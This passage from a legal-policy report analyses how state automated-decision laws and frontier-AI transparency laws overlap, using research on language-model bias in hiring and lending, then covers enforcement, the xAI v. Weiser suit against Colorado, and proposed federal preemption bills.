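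A safety measure can also produce unfair results. A filter that blocks text about dangerous viruses might stop the model from reading virologists' résumés, so a drug company's recruiter never sees them. The developer may have promised exactly this filter in its framework. Colorado requires the résumé ranker's vendor to announce a change in the tool's limitations, and requires the drug company to explain its use of the tool to the people it rejects. Neither Colorado's act nor the frontier laws require anyone to test the ranker before the developer deploys the filter.

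This tension can lead to a breach of contract. An employer worried about unannounced updates may require its vendor to give 30 days' notice of each one, but the vendor can't do that if the frontier developer withdraws a model overnight. The contract needs an exception for urgent safety changes.

### A conflict of the developer's own making

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework never to tell customers about weaknesses in its safeguards. It later sells the model as a hiring tool in Colorado and learns that the model's virus filter is dropping qualified applicants. Colorado requires the developer to describe this known limitation to the employer, but doing so would break its framework and therefore violate SB 53.

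The company could argue that SB 53 now protects the information from disclosure, which would allow the company to withhold it in Colorado. But a court might not let a company create that protection through its own promise. If the argument fails, the two laws conflict.

The developer can resolve the conflict by changing the framework, but it would be better if the promise included an exception from the start for disclosures that other laws require.

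### How the laws treat other laws

Colorado's act states twice that complying with it is no defense under other laws. SB 53 provides that its duties add to those under other laws, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's act have nearly identical clauses. A developer therefore can't use its transparency report as a defense to a Colorado complaint about missing documentation, or use its Colorado documentation to excuse the lack of a framework required by the transparency laws.

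These clauses don't settle which law prevails if a company can't obey both. SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal government entity, such as one that forbids the company to reveal that a model exists. It has no rule for a conflict with another state's law. A court would probably look first for a reading that lets the company obey both laws. Such a reading should be easy to find in disputes about secrecy, because the frontier acts allow redactions needed to comply with any federal or state law.

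SB 53 overrides any local measure adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, couldn't now require developers to submit their frameworks to the city for approval. SB 53 wouldn't stop it from regulating bias in hiring software, even if the employer were a frontier developer.

Illinois's clause is broader. It makes the regulation of "artificial intelligence frontier models" an exclusive state power, has no cut-off date and isn't limited to catastrophic risk. Home-rule cities such as Chicago, which otherwise have wide powers over their own affairs, therefore can't regulate these models. A Chicago ordinance on employers' use of ranking software would probably survive, since it would regulate employers, but one that required bias tests of frontier models sold for hiring probably wouldn't. New York's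 act has no clause on local rules, so it doesn't override New York City's hiring-audit law.

### Is the combined burden too heavy?

Industry's complaints mostly concern differences between states, not the burden of obeying both kinds of law. CCIA argues that Colorado's low threshold gives technology providers differing obligations "without a commensurate gain in consumer protection". It asked the state for safe harbors for companies that meet substantially similar requirements elsewhere. Privacy World similarly regretted, in *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations* (2025), that California's detailed rules on assessments differ materially from Colorado's. On frontier AI, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls the New York law "another unique state standard", in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace a patchwork of state laws with federal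 legislation.

The complaint is weaker for the frontier laws, which Davis Wright Tremaine regards as effectively a national compliance standard. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that New York's amendment may make it somewhat easier to comply in several states. A developer can handle many of the remaining differences by following the stricter rule, for example by reporting incidents to California within New York's 72-hour deadline.

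CCIA has a better case on decision rules, because an employer hiring in California and Colorado must send different notices and apply different tests for when to send them. But the safe harbor it wants could undo much of Colorado's act. If meeting California's threshold were enough in Colorado, a Denver employer whose recruiters analyzed every file alongside a ranking would owe applicants nothing, because California's ADMT notice rules don't apply to such decisions.

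Legislators justify the frontier laws by the harms they address, which explains why a state might want both kinds of law. SB 53's findings refer to alerting the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Senator Mary Edly-Allen described the Illinois act as putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

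Two justified duties can still require more paperwork than necessary, so the objection about cost remains. But only large frontier developers can owe the full set of frontier duties. The frontier laws add no duties for a five-person vendor that has never trained a frontier model. Its extra costs come from differences in how states define an automated decision.

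## Which harms and systems do both sets of rules miss?

A company can comply with every law described so far and still sell or use a model that treats people unfairly. This can happen because neither set of rules covers the system, or because a rule covers it but doesn't require anyone to check for unfair treatment. Discrimination, credit and consumer-protection laws close some of these gaps, because they also apply to decisions that software makes or influences.

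### A biased model that thousands of employers use

Suppose 10,000 employers use the same frontier model to suggest starting salaries, and its suggestions are 2 percent lower for women than for equally qualified men. On an $80,000 salary, the difference is $1,600 a year. If a million women accepted such offers, together they would lose $1.6 billion a year. Because the loss comes from a million separate offers, the frontier laws would still not treat it as a catastrophic risk, and the developer could leave it out of its published documents.

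A gap of that size is plausible. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but signaled different genders and racial or ethnic groups. Five language models, told to act as either a recruiter or a senior personnel expert, estimated a salary for each version. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

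Names and pronouns explain only part of this difference, because the researchers also described the men with stereotypically male words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic". In a smaller test on 300 résumés, they gave both versions identical descriptions. Three of the four models still gave higher estimates for the version with a male name, title and pronouns in the recruiter role, but only one did in the expert role. The findings are also limited because most of the models were old by late 2026 and the researchers tested salary estimates, not actual offers.

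Interview decisions show a different pattern. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose White applicants for a phone screen 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favored Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. Most later models also favored women, so a company that tested only interview decisions could miss a salary gap favoring men.

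The automated-decision rules would cover many of the 10,000 employers, but each notice under those rules goes to one person, so a woman offered $78,400 can't see what the model would have suggested for a man. In Colorado she may not even get an explanation, because slightly lower pay may not count as an adverse outcome.

The developer's documents might not help either. The Colorado General Assembly required developers to disclose "known limitations" but not to test for unknown ones, so a developer that never compared the salaries its tool suggests for men's and women's résumés has no difference to report. California's risk assessment is more likely to reveal the problem, because the business must consider discrimination and lower pay. But if a manager properly reviews each suggested salary, the business doesn't have to assess the tool's use for those decisions.

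### Models below the frontier threshold

The frontier laws don't apply to a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however many decision tools use it. Small models are far below that threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text, so a model with eight billion parameters would need about two quadrillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than developers of such models have reported using.

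This gap exists even for large frontier developers, which owe no transparency report for a small, cheap model they sell if its training stayed below the threshold. A vendor that processes thousands of routine applications has a financial reason to choose such a model.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied, all from neighborhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Each model judged every application twice, once with the original neighborhood's figures and once with those of a mostly White neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's finances stayed the same.

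Three of the four models denied the original versions significantly more often than the versions with a mostly White neighborhood. The gap was largest for majority-Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 percent of the original versions and 34.0 percent of the altered ones.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions but a large one in its reasons. When it denied both versions of an application from those New York neighborhoods, it gave "Other", a reason an applicant can't do much with, in 51.3 percent of the original versions and 7.7 percent of the others. A model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for minority neighborhoods in several comparisons, although the researchers had given it no credit information.

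Telling a model to be fair did not reliably narrow the gap. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighborhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

These results probably overstate the problem in real lending. The researchers told the models the percentage of minority residents in each neighborhood, which a careful lender would leave out, and had no credit scores to provide. They also did not test a human reviewer or a large commercial model. The experiment shows that applicants with identical finances can get different decisions, but not how often lenders wrongly deny borrowers because of such a model.

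Neither set of rules requires a document that would necessarily have revealed the defect. In Colorado, a vendor of a lending tool built on one of these models must document the tool, but neither the vendor nor the model's maker has to run a paired test. A denial letter can give the reasons for the decision without showing that the same application would have succeeded from another neighborhood.

Fisher Phillips advises businesses to ask AI vendors whether their models fall within the frontier definitions. The question is sensible for catastrophic risk, but a lender cannot learn from the answer whether a model is biased.

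### A California employer that is too small

Suppose a restaurant group in Fresno has annual revenue of $20 million and doesn't trade in personal data. It receives 3,000 job applications a year, and its software rejects most of them before anyone reads them. California's ADMT rules don't cover these fully automated rejections because the group isn't a "business" under the state's privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan expects that law's revenue threshold for 2027 to be about $28 million.

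The applicants therefore have no right to a notice or an explanation under those rules, and the group doesn't have to do a risk assessment. The group would have to give its applicants notices if it operated in Colorado.

The threshold also affects what the group can learn about its own software. A vendor must supply facts for a risk assessment only to other businesses that the privacy law covers, so it doesn't clearly owe the restaurant group any. If the vendor is large enough and trained the tool on personal information, it may have had to assess that training. That assessment might cover bias, but the group has no right to see it. The threshold spares small companies the paperwork, but they are also the least likely to have anyone who can test a hiring tool.

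### A reviewer who follows the software

California's ADMT rules also don't apply when a decision involves enough human judgment, which National Law Review calls the "human involvement" exception. The exception protects applicants only if reviewers notice and correct the software's mistakes, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI recommendations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two of the qualified candidates were White and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The analysis covered 1,526 scenarios.

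For high-status jobs, participants favored White candidates 49 percent of the time when they saw no recommendations, 75 percent when the software moderately favored White candidates, and 90 percent when it recommended only White candidates. Participants also followed the software when it favored the other group. The recommendations influenced even some participants who rated them as poor.

The study's design made it easy to agree with the software. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie. Participants were also paid online volunteers with no stake in whom an employer hired. Recruiters might resist more when one candidate is plainly better. But a similar process could arguably pass California's test, because participants had the résumés and could reject the recommendations. An employer would also have to show that its reviewers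 knew how to interpret the recommendations.

Evidence from a real recruitment service is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 recruiting jobs over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where one of them works. They compared women's chances of selection with men's, so that a ratio of 1 would mean equal chances:

| Stage | Women's chances relative to men's |
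|---|---|
| Top of the software's list, in jobs where recruiters looked at it | 0.710 |
| Candidates whom recruiters contacted from that list | 0.791 |
| Candidates whom they found by searching afterward | 0.876 |
| All candidates contacted in those jobs | 0.854 |
| Candidates contacted in jobs where recruiters ignored the list | 0.813 |

When recruiters reviewed the list, they closed a little over a quarter of the gap to equal chances. They did better when they searched for more candidates themselves. A recruiter who opens only the software's top 20 files can't find the people it missed. The study doesn't prove that using the list made recruiters fairer, because they chose which jobs to use it for. Jobindex also hid names, photographs and gender from the search results, whereas names signaled race in the American experiment.

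Training and explanations may not stop AI recommendations from influencing the people who review them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a 2026 experiment, found that knowledge of the task helped people judge cases more accurately, but AI recommendations still shifted how much evidence they wanted before saying yes. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), explanations of an AI system's fairness in parole decisions reduced bias but had no significant effect on people's tendency to defer to the system.

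Overriding software doesn't always improve a decision. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes one experiment in which judges followed a tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time, and other studies that found frequent overrides. Some overrides may reflect the judges' racial bias.

If a California employer's reviewers pass the human-involvement test, the employer may never record how often those reviewers follow a biased ranking. Colorado's act covers more of these decisions but doesn't require employers to compare results for different groups.

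### A chatbot used against its provider's policy

Suppose a property manager in Boulder pastes 30 rental applications into a consumer chatbot and asks which tenants to choose. The provider's policy forbids using the chatbot for housing decisions. On the more sensible reading of Colorado's exclusion for language tools, the act still covers the chatbot because the manager intends to use it for such a decision, so the manager must give the applicants notices.

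The provider owes the manager nothing, because it never offered the chatbot for this purpose. The manager therefore has no documentation of the chatbot's limitations or instructions for reviewing its output, and can tell a rejected applicant little about the chatbot. The act's limit on developers' liability probably protects the provider too.

If the chatbot runs on a frontier model, the transparency report will include the ban but doesn't have to show how often users break it. The applicants will probably find out only if the manager, who is already ignoring the provider's terms, sends the notices.

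In California, the manager's duties depend on the company's size and on how much a person contributes to the decision, not on the provider's policy.

### An agent that never rejects anyone

An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little supervision. Suppose a landlord uses one to handle inquiries about 80 apartments. It decides which emails to answer first, offers viewing times, sends reminders and closes an inquiry after two days without a reply. It answers emails in fluent English within minutes but takes five hours to answer those in less fluent English. By the time those renters see an apartment, somebody else has usually taken it.

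Small differences compound over several steps. If one group gets through each of five steps 97 percent as often as everyone else, it reaches the end about 86 percent as often (0.97⁵). None of the experiments described here measured this effect in an agent.

California's rules probably don't cover the renters' loss, since they exclude rejections made solely because the unit is taken. Colorado's act excludes "routine scheduling" and customer-service triage, but only when they do not materially influence access to something like housing. The landlord could argue that each email was routine. The renters could reply that the exclusion refers to "business processes" as well as individual decisions, so the whole sequence of emails matters.

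The renters have the better argument under Colorado's text, but they may never have a reason to make it. If the landlord didn't recognize a consequential decision, it probably posted no notice and kept no record of response times. The frontier laws don't help, because an agent that delays emails poses no catastrophic risk.

### What other law still covers

Colorado's act leaves existing claims intact, including those under product-liability law. Other laws apply to each of the cases above, although a victim may struggle to get the evidence:

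| Case | Other law that may apply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A model suggests lower pay for women | Equal-pay and employment discrimination law | Each woman sees only her own offer |
| A small model influences mortgage denials | Fair-lending law, and a federal rule requiring specific reasons for denial | The bias shows only when someone compares many applications |
| A small California employer automates hiring | California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, for employers with five or more employees | Applicants may not know that software rejected them |
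| A recruiter follows a biased ranking | The same act, whose regulations also cover software that assists a human | The employer holds the records |
| A manager breaks a chatbot's terms | Fair-housing law | The provider may not share the liability |
| An agent delays some renters | Fair-housing law | Nobody may have kept the response times |

Existing law can also apply to the companies that supply these tools. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, a supplier of hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

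Some unfair treatment may escape even discrimination law. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 500 candidates and nine of those models score the applications. Across 414,000 evaluations, the scores depended partly on which model had written the letter. In the worst pairing, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones only because of which models wrote the letters. Candidates whose letters came from models small enough to run free on a laptop did worst.

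Using the wrong writing tool doesn't put an applicant in a protected group. The applicant might learn from Colorado's notice that software scored the letter, but probably not that the score reflected the writing tool's style. An employer that knew about the problem could reduce the effect by choosing a different scoring model.

### Should states join the two sets of rules?

One argument for keeping the rules separate is that a frontier framework that also covered hiring, lending and housing could become so long that weapons testing got less attention. The two kinds of review also take different expertise. A biologist can judge whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, while a statistician and an employment lawyer are better placed to judge a résumé ranker. Separate rules also spare a five-person vendor the cost of writing about catastrophic risk.

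Experiments also show that a model's bias has to be tested in each use, which is what automated-decision rules regulate. Gao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B favored applicants with Black names for interviews, but Agarwal and colleagues found that it denied more mortgages in majority-Black neighborhoods. A general statement about that model's racial bias would have misled either the employer or the lender.

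States could connect the rules without merging them. A developer that allows its model to be used for hiring could test it for that use and give customers the results, while keeping its framework focused on catastrophic risk. CalPrivacy and the emergency-management office could keep their separate jobs.

The case for joining the two sets of rules is that a defect in a model spreads to every business that uses it. If 10,000 employers use the model that underpays women, each sees only its own applicants and may have too few to notice a 2 percent pay gap, and none can inspect the training data. The developer could run one large test and correct the model for everyone.

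Opponents can answer that a business doesn't need to see inside a model to find bias. The researchers who tested models for hiring and lending mostly submitted matched applications and compared the results, and an employer could do the same with its own job descriptions. It would learn more about its own hiring this way than from a developer's general test.

That is realistic for a large bank but much less so for the restaurant group in Fresno. Each business also has to repeat the test when the model changes. Of the three OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues highlight, the first favored White names, the second favored Black names, and the third showed no significant gap. Thousands of customers would have to run similar tests after each update, although the developer could do much of the work once for all of them.

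Colorado's repealed act came closer to joining the two approaches, because its duty of care applied to both developers and deployers. EPIC notes that the legislature also removed requirements to report to the attorney general. Because the act never took effect, there is no evidence on whether those duties would have exposed defects like these.

The best argument for connecting the two sets of rules supports only a narrow duty. Developers that permit or promote the use of their models for consequential decisions should test the models for those uses and report the results for each version. This duty shouldn't depend on the frontier threshold, because all four models in the mortgage experiment are probably far below it. It would still be hard to apply to models that anyone can download, since their developers may not know who is using them to decide on loans.

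## Who enforces these laws, and could courts or federal law displace them?

State officials enforce almost all of these duties, and people rejected by automated decisions mostly can't sue under them. From January 2027, a job applicant who never gets Colorado's required disclosure can complain to the state's attorney general but can't sue the employer over it. For now, a federal court order also stops the attorney general from acting. No federal measure adopted so far overrides any of the state laws.

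### Enforcers and penalties

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Cure period | Can individuals sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California ADMT regulations | CalPrivacy and the attorney general | $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional or involving a child under 16 (2025 figures, which rise with inflation) | None guaranteed, though CalPrivacy can allow time | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Attorney general only | $20,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the victim is 60 or older, under the state's Consumer Protection Act | 60 days, with exceptions, until 2030 | No |
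| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only | None | Only whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for large frontier developers only | None | No |

The Illinois attorney general can seek civil penalties from large frontier developers that violate SB 315. The Connecticut attorney general enforces SB 5's rules on tools used in employment decisions. Penalties in both states may differ from those in the table, and the enacted texts set the amounts and any cure period.

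New York divides the work. The office in the Department of Financial Services receives developers' filings, while the attorney general goes to court.

An employer can face a larger penalty than a frontier developer. Colorado's Consumer Protection Act counts a separate violation for each consumer, so an employer that fails to write to 300 rejected applicants could owe up to $6 million, though a judge would probably award far less for an honest mistake. A frontier developer owes California at most $1 million for a single breach of its own framework, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

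Colorado's cure period also makes the ceiling unlikely. Under the act, if the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company gets a notice and 60 days to fix it. The attorney general can skip this step if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. An employer can send a late letter within the 60 days, but a tenant who needed one in time to contest a refusal may already have lost the apartment. The act lets the attorney general decide whether a cure is possible in such a case. The cure provision expires on January 1, 2030.

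The act gives the Department of Law only $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it needs 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. In a letter accompanying the October draft rules, the department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a promise isn't binding. The Chamber asked for a 12-month delay or a grace period, or at least staged deadlines.

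### One faulty update, several enforcers or none

Suppose a frontier developer updates its model in March 2027, and a hiring tool built on the model starts treating applicants with foreign degrees as if they had no degree. An employer using the tool wrongly rejects 300 applicants in Colorado and 200 in California before anyone notices.

The mistake itself doesn't violate Colorado's ADMT act, which doesn't require decisions to be correct. The attorney general would have a case against the employer if it sent no disclosures, and against the tool's vendor if the vendor knew or should have known about the change and didn't announce it within a reasonable time.

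In California, CalPrivacy could act if the software rejected people without human involvement and the employer had given no pre-use notice, or if the employer didn't update its risk assessment after the harm increased. The state's attorney general could bring the same case, but California's privacy statute doesn't let both collect penalties for the same violation. Colorado and California could each penalize the employer, because no such rule applies between the states.

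Civil-rights agencies in both states might also take an interest, because people with foreign degrees often share a national origin. Civil-rights law is the route that lets the applicants themselves sue, usually after filing a complaint with the agency. Illinois's HB 3773 works similarly, since it is part of the state's Human Rights Act.

The officials who enforce the frontier laws would probably have no grounds to act, because five hundred wrongful rejections are not a critical safety incident. They could act against the developer only if it broke some other duty, for example by releasing a substantially modified model without a transparency report.

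If the update had dropped every tenth résumé at random, there might be no violation. The employer could have sent every notice, the vendor could have announced the update as soon as it noticed a change, and no protected group would have been harmed more than another. A rejected applicant in Colorado could still ask for human review, which might be the only way anyone discovers the fault.

### Enforcement so far

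Most of the duties are too new to have produced cases. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and no penalty under it appears to have been made public. Connecticut's first provisions took effect on October 1. One of them requires employers to disclose in certain layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

CalPrivacy has enforced older parts of the same privacy law against employers. In September 2025 it fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million in a case that partly concerned the company's privacy notice to job applicants. Employers have some reason to expect the agency to look at hiring when the ADMT duties begin.

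Attorneys general can also sue AI companies without relying on AI statutes. On October 14, 2026, eight of them filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own state courts under laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. In *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) sees a new willingness to move quickly against AI developers. The older trade practices laws cover false claims about any kind of safety, whereas the frontier laws ban a narrower set of false claims.

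### How Colorado divides liability for discrimination

When someone sues under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, the ADMT act requires the court to split liability between the deployer and the developer by relative fault. If an applicant wins $200,000 and the court finds the employer 75 percent at fault and the vendor 25 percent, the employer's share is $150,000 and the vendor's is $50,000.

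This division can hurt the applicant if the vendor is bankrupt. Joint and several liability would let the applicant collect the full amount from either company. The act doesn't create such liability, but leaves it in place where existing law provides it.

A developer isn't liable under this part of the act for uses outside the tool's intended purpose, and a published ban on hiring uses can help prove that hiring was outside it. If a vendor sells software for scheduling warehouse shifts and an employer uses its reliability scores to choose whom to promote, only the employer is liable for any resulting discrimination. The maker of a general-purpose model is probably also protected if a vendor turns the model into a résumé ranker without the maker's involvement.

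The protection covers only liability "under this section", so an applicant might still try a product-liability claim against the developer. A state also can't shield a developer from federal discrimination law.

The act's ban on shifting this liability by contract limits a common term in which software vendors ask customers to cover any legal claims that arise from using the product. In Colorado, such a term can't make an employer pay damages for the vendor's own discriminatory acts, and an employer can't shift its own liability to the vendor. This should give both a reason to test the tool. They can still buy insurance, and contract terms on unrelated matters, such as late payment, remain valid.

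The ban's exception for off-purpose uses applies only if the developer has met its documentation duties, but the protection from liability has no such condition. A developer that never wrote its documentation could therefore avoid a share of the damages for an off-purpose use but be unable to enforce a clause making the employer pay the developer's legal bills.

The act is less clear about a clause that caps the vendor's total liability to the employer at, say, one year's fees. It voids terms that have the *effect* of holding a company harmless for its own discrimination, and a low cap comes close to doing that. Lawyers will probably argue about such caps until a court decides.

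### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general on April 9, 2026 over the original Colorado AI Act and its duty of care. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, a case summary with the court's docket, lists six constitutional claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause.

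xAI's central claim was that building a model is a form of expression, and that retraining it to remove perceived bias changes that expression. The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*, xAI called this exclusion viewpoint discrimination, arguing that the state prohibited only the unequal treatment it disapproved of. In its complaint, xAI also challenged the act's disclosure duties as compelled speech.

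The US Department of Justice joined the case on April 24. It argued that the act violated equal protection by pressing companies to consider race and sex when they adjusted their systems. The judge had to let the department join because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to enter equal-protection cases that the attorney general certifies are of general public importance.

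On April 27, a magistrate judge approved a pause that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado had all requested. The order bars the attorney general from starting enforcement or an investigation over violations of the 2024 act "or any legislation replacing or amending" it in the 2026 session. It therefore also covers SB 26-189, which Polis signed less than three weeks later.

Even after the pause ends, the attorney general cannot pursue companies for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. If the judge ruled on March 1, 2027, for example, the attorney general could not pursue an employer for letters it failed to send in January.

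The order pausing enforcement of the Colorado AI Act is more naturally read as covering everyone, since its wording names no particular company and refers to alleged violations in general. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports it that way, while Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* says that Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI. An employer would still be unwise to skip the notices, because the judge could change the order and the pause doesn't affect discrimination suits.

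xAI must file its injunction request, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado finally adopts its rules. Counting from November 19 gives a deadline of December 17, 2026, though the period could start later if that day's vote was not the final adoption. The docket, last updated on November 16, shows no such request. A ruling before the act takes effect on January 1 therefore looks unlikely.

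xAI will have to rewrite much of its case. The legislature has repealed the duty of care and the definition with the diversity exemption, which were the targets of the equal-protection claim and the viewpoint claim. The new act still makes businesses tell people about their software, so the compelled-speech argument has something left to attack. That claim is harder to win when the required statement is a plain fact, such as the statement that software ranked an application.

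### Would the same arguments work against the frontier laws?

The equal-protection argument would not apply to the frontier laws, which don't mention race or sex and don't require anyone to adjust how a model treats different groups. The argument is stronger against Illinois's HB 3773, since an employer might respond to its ban on discriminatory effects by changing a tool to even out results between groups.

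The viewpoint argument is nearly as weak against the frontier laws, because they don't tell a developer what its model should say. A developer might complain that SB 53 makes it keep a filter on its model, but only if the developer promised that filter in its own framework.

The frontier laws may be more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge than the automated decision-making laws. Courts usually let a state require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. A notice that software was used to rank someone fits that description better than a company's account of how it judges the chance that its model will help someone build a weapon. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, partly because it forced them to take positions on disputed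 questions. The same appeals court would hear a challenge to SB 53. California would answer that a framework describes the developer's own testing and safeguards, and that the developer chooses the thresholds itself. California seems to have the stronger argument, but the question is open.

xAI has already tried the approach elsewhere. Hoodline's *Musk's xAI Slaps Colorado With Lawsuit Over Chatbot Crackdown* (2026) mentions the company's challenge, late in 2025, to a California transparency law on generative AI.

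Both groups of laws could be challenged under the Commerce Clause on the ground that they unduly burden trade among the states. A frontier developer normally releases one model for the whole country, so a report that California requires is in practice a national report, whereas an employer can limit the letter Colorado requires to applicants Colorado protects. The frontier laws therefore have larger effects outside their own states. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules for selling pork in 2023, and none of the AI laws favors local companies over outsiders.

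Both groups of laws also use vague terms, which raises an issue under the Due Process Clause. Colorado explains "materially influence" through a set of rules and a presumption. The frontier laws leave the definition of "substantially modified" to each developer's own framework. This makes the term vague but gives developers some protection, because they can follow the definition they wrote.

### Federal action so far

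A federal statute can override state law, and so can a regulation that Congress has authorized an agency to make. An order from the president to federal agencies can't do so by itself. The main federal measures stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Effect on decision rules | Effect on frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | In force for federal agencies | No displacement; lawsuits and funding pressure | The same |
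| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | Recommendation to Congress | None unless enacted | None unless enacted |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, July 2026 | Proposed | Aimed at laws like Colorado's repealed act | Not the main target |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Discussion draft | Possible effect on developers' duties | Could displace all three for three years |
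| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | In House committees | Mostly none | Would bar new duties in three areas |
| Proposed rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Proposal | Probably none | Would displace only weaker laws |

The executive order told the US attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband program, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The Justice Department's intervention in Denver fits this policy. A win there would rest on constitutional grounds and would not show that the order itself can override a state law.

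The White House framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress hasn't enacted one.

The FTC went further than other agencies on July 1, when it voted 2 to 0 to invite comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. The proposal says that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that Colorado had already repealed that law. The FTC's theory fits the replacement law poorly, because the new law requires notices and human review but doesn't require companies to change their software's output. Even a final policy statement would only set out the FTC's view, and a court would have to decide whether that view was correct.

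### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote both House measures. They released the first, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as combining frontier transparency duties, incident reporting and whistleblower protection with a three-year limit on state laws. On DLA Piper's reading in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that limit could displace several state laws on developers, including all three frontier laws. On the same reading, it might also have displaced Colorado's documentation duties for makers of decision tools. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

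The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) ties this limit to catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The bill expressly preserves generally applicable laws and rules for deployers and users, so a Denver employer would still have to give its required notices. A vendor's duty to describe a hiring tool's limitations would probably survive too, because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk, although a court that read "developer" and "risk transparency" broadly could disagree.

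How much state law is displaced could depend heavily on the word "new". Read alone, it might cover only duties that states adopt after Congress acts, which would leave the existing frontier laws in force, including Illinois's audit requirement. It might also cover any state duty beyond the federal ones, which would effectively repeal the audit requirement.

In exchange, the federal government would get stronger powers than any of the three states has. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

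LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on July 23. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. The new House will have a Democratic majority, and on November 19 Trahan proposed a different approach, floor preemption, in which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

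A federal floor could be hard to apply when a state law is stricter on some duties and weaker on others. If a federal law required incident reports within 48 hours but no audits, for example, Illinois's law would be weaker on reports and stronger on audits. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or duty by duty, and who decides could matter as much as the federal law's wording.

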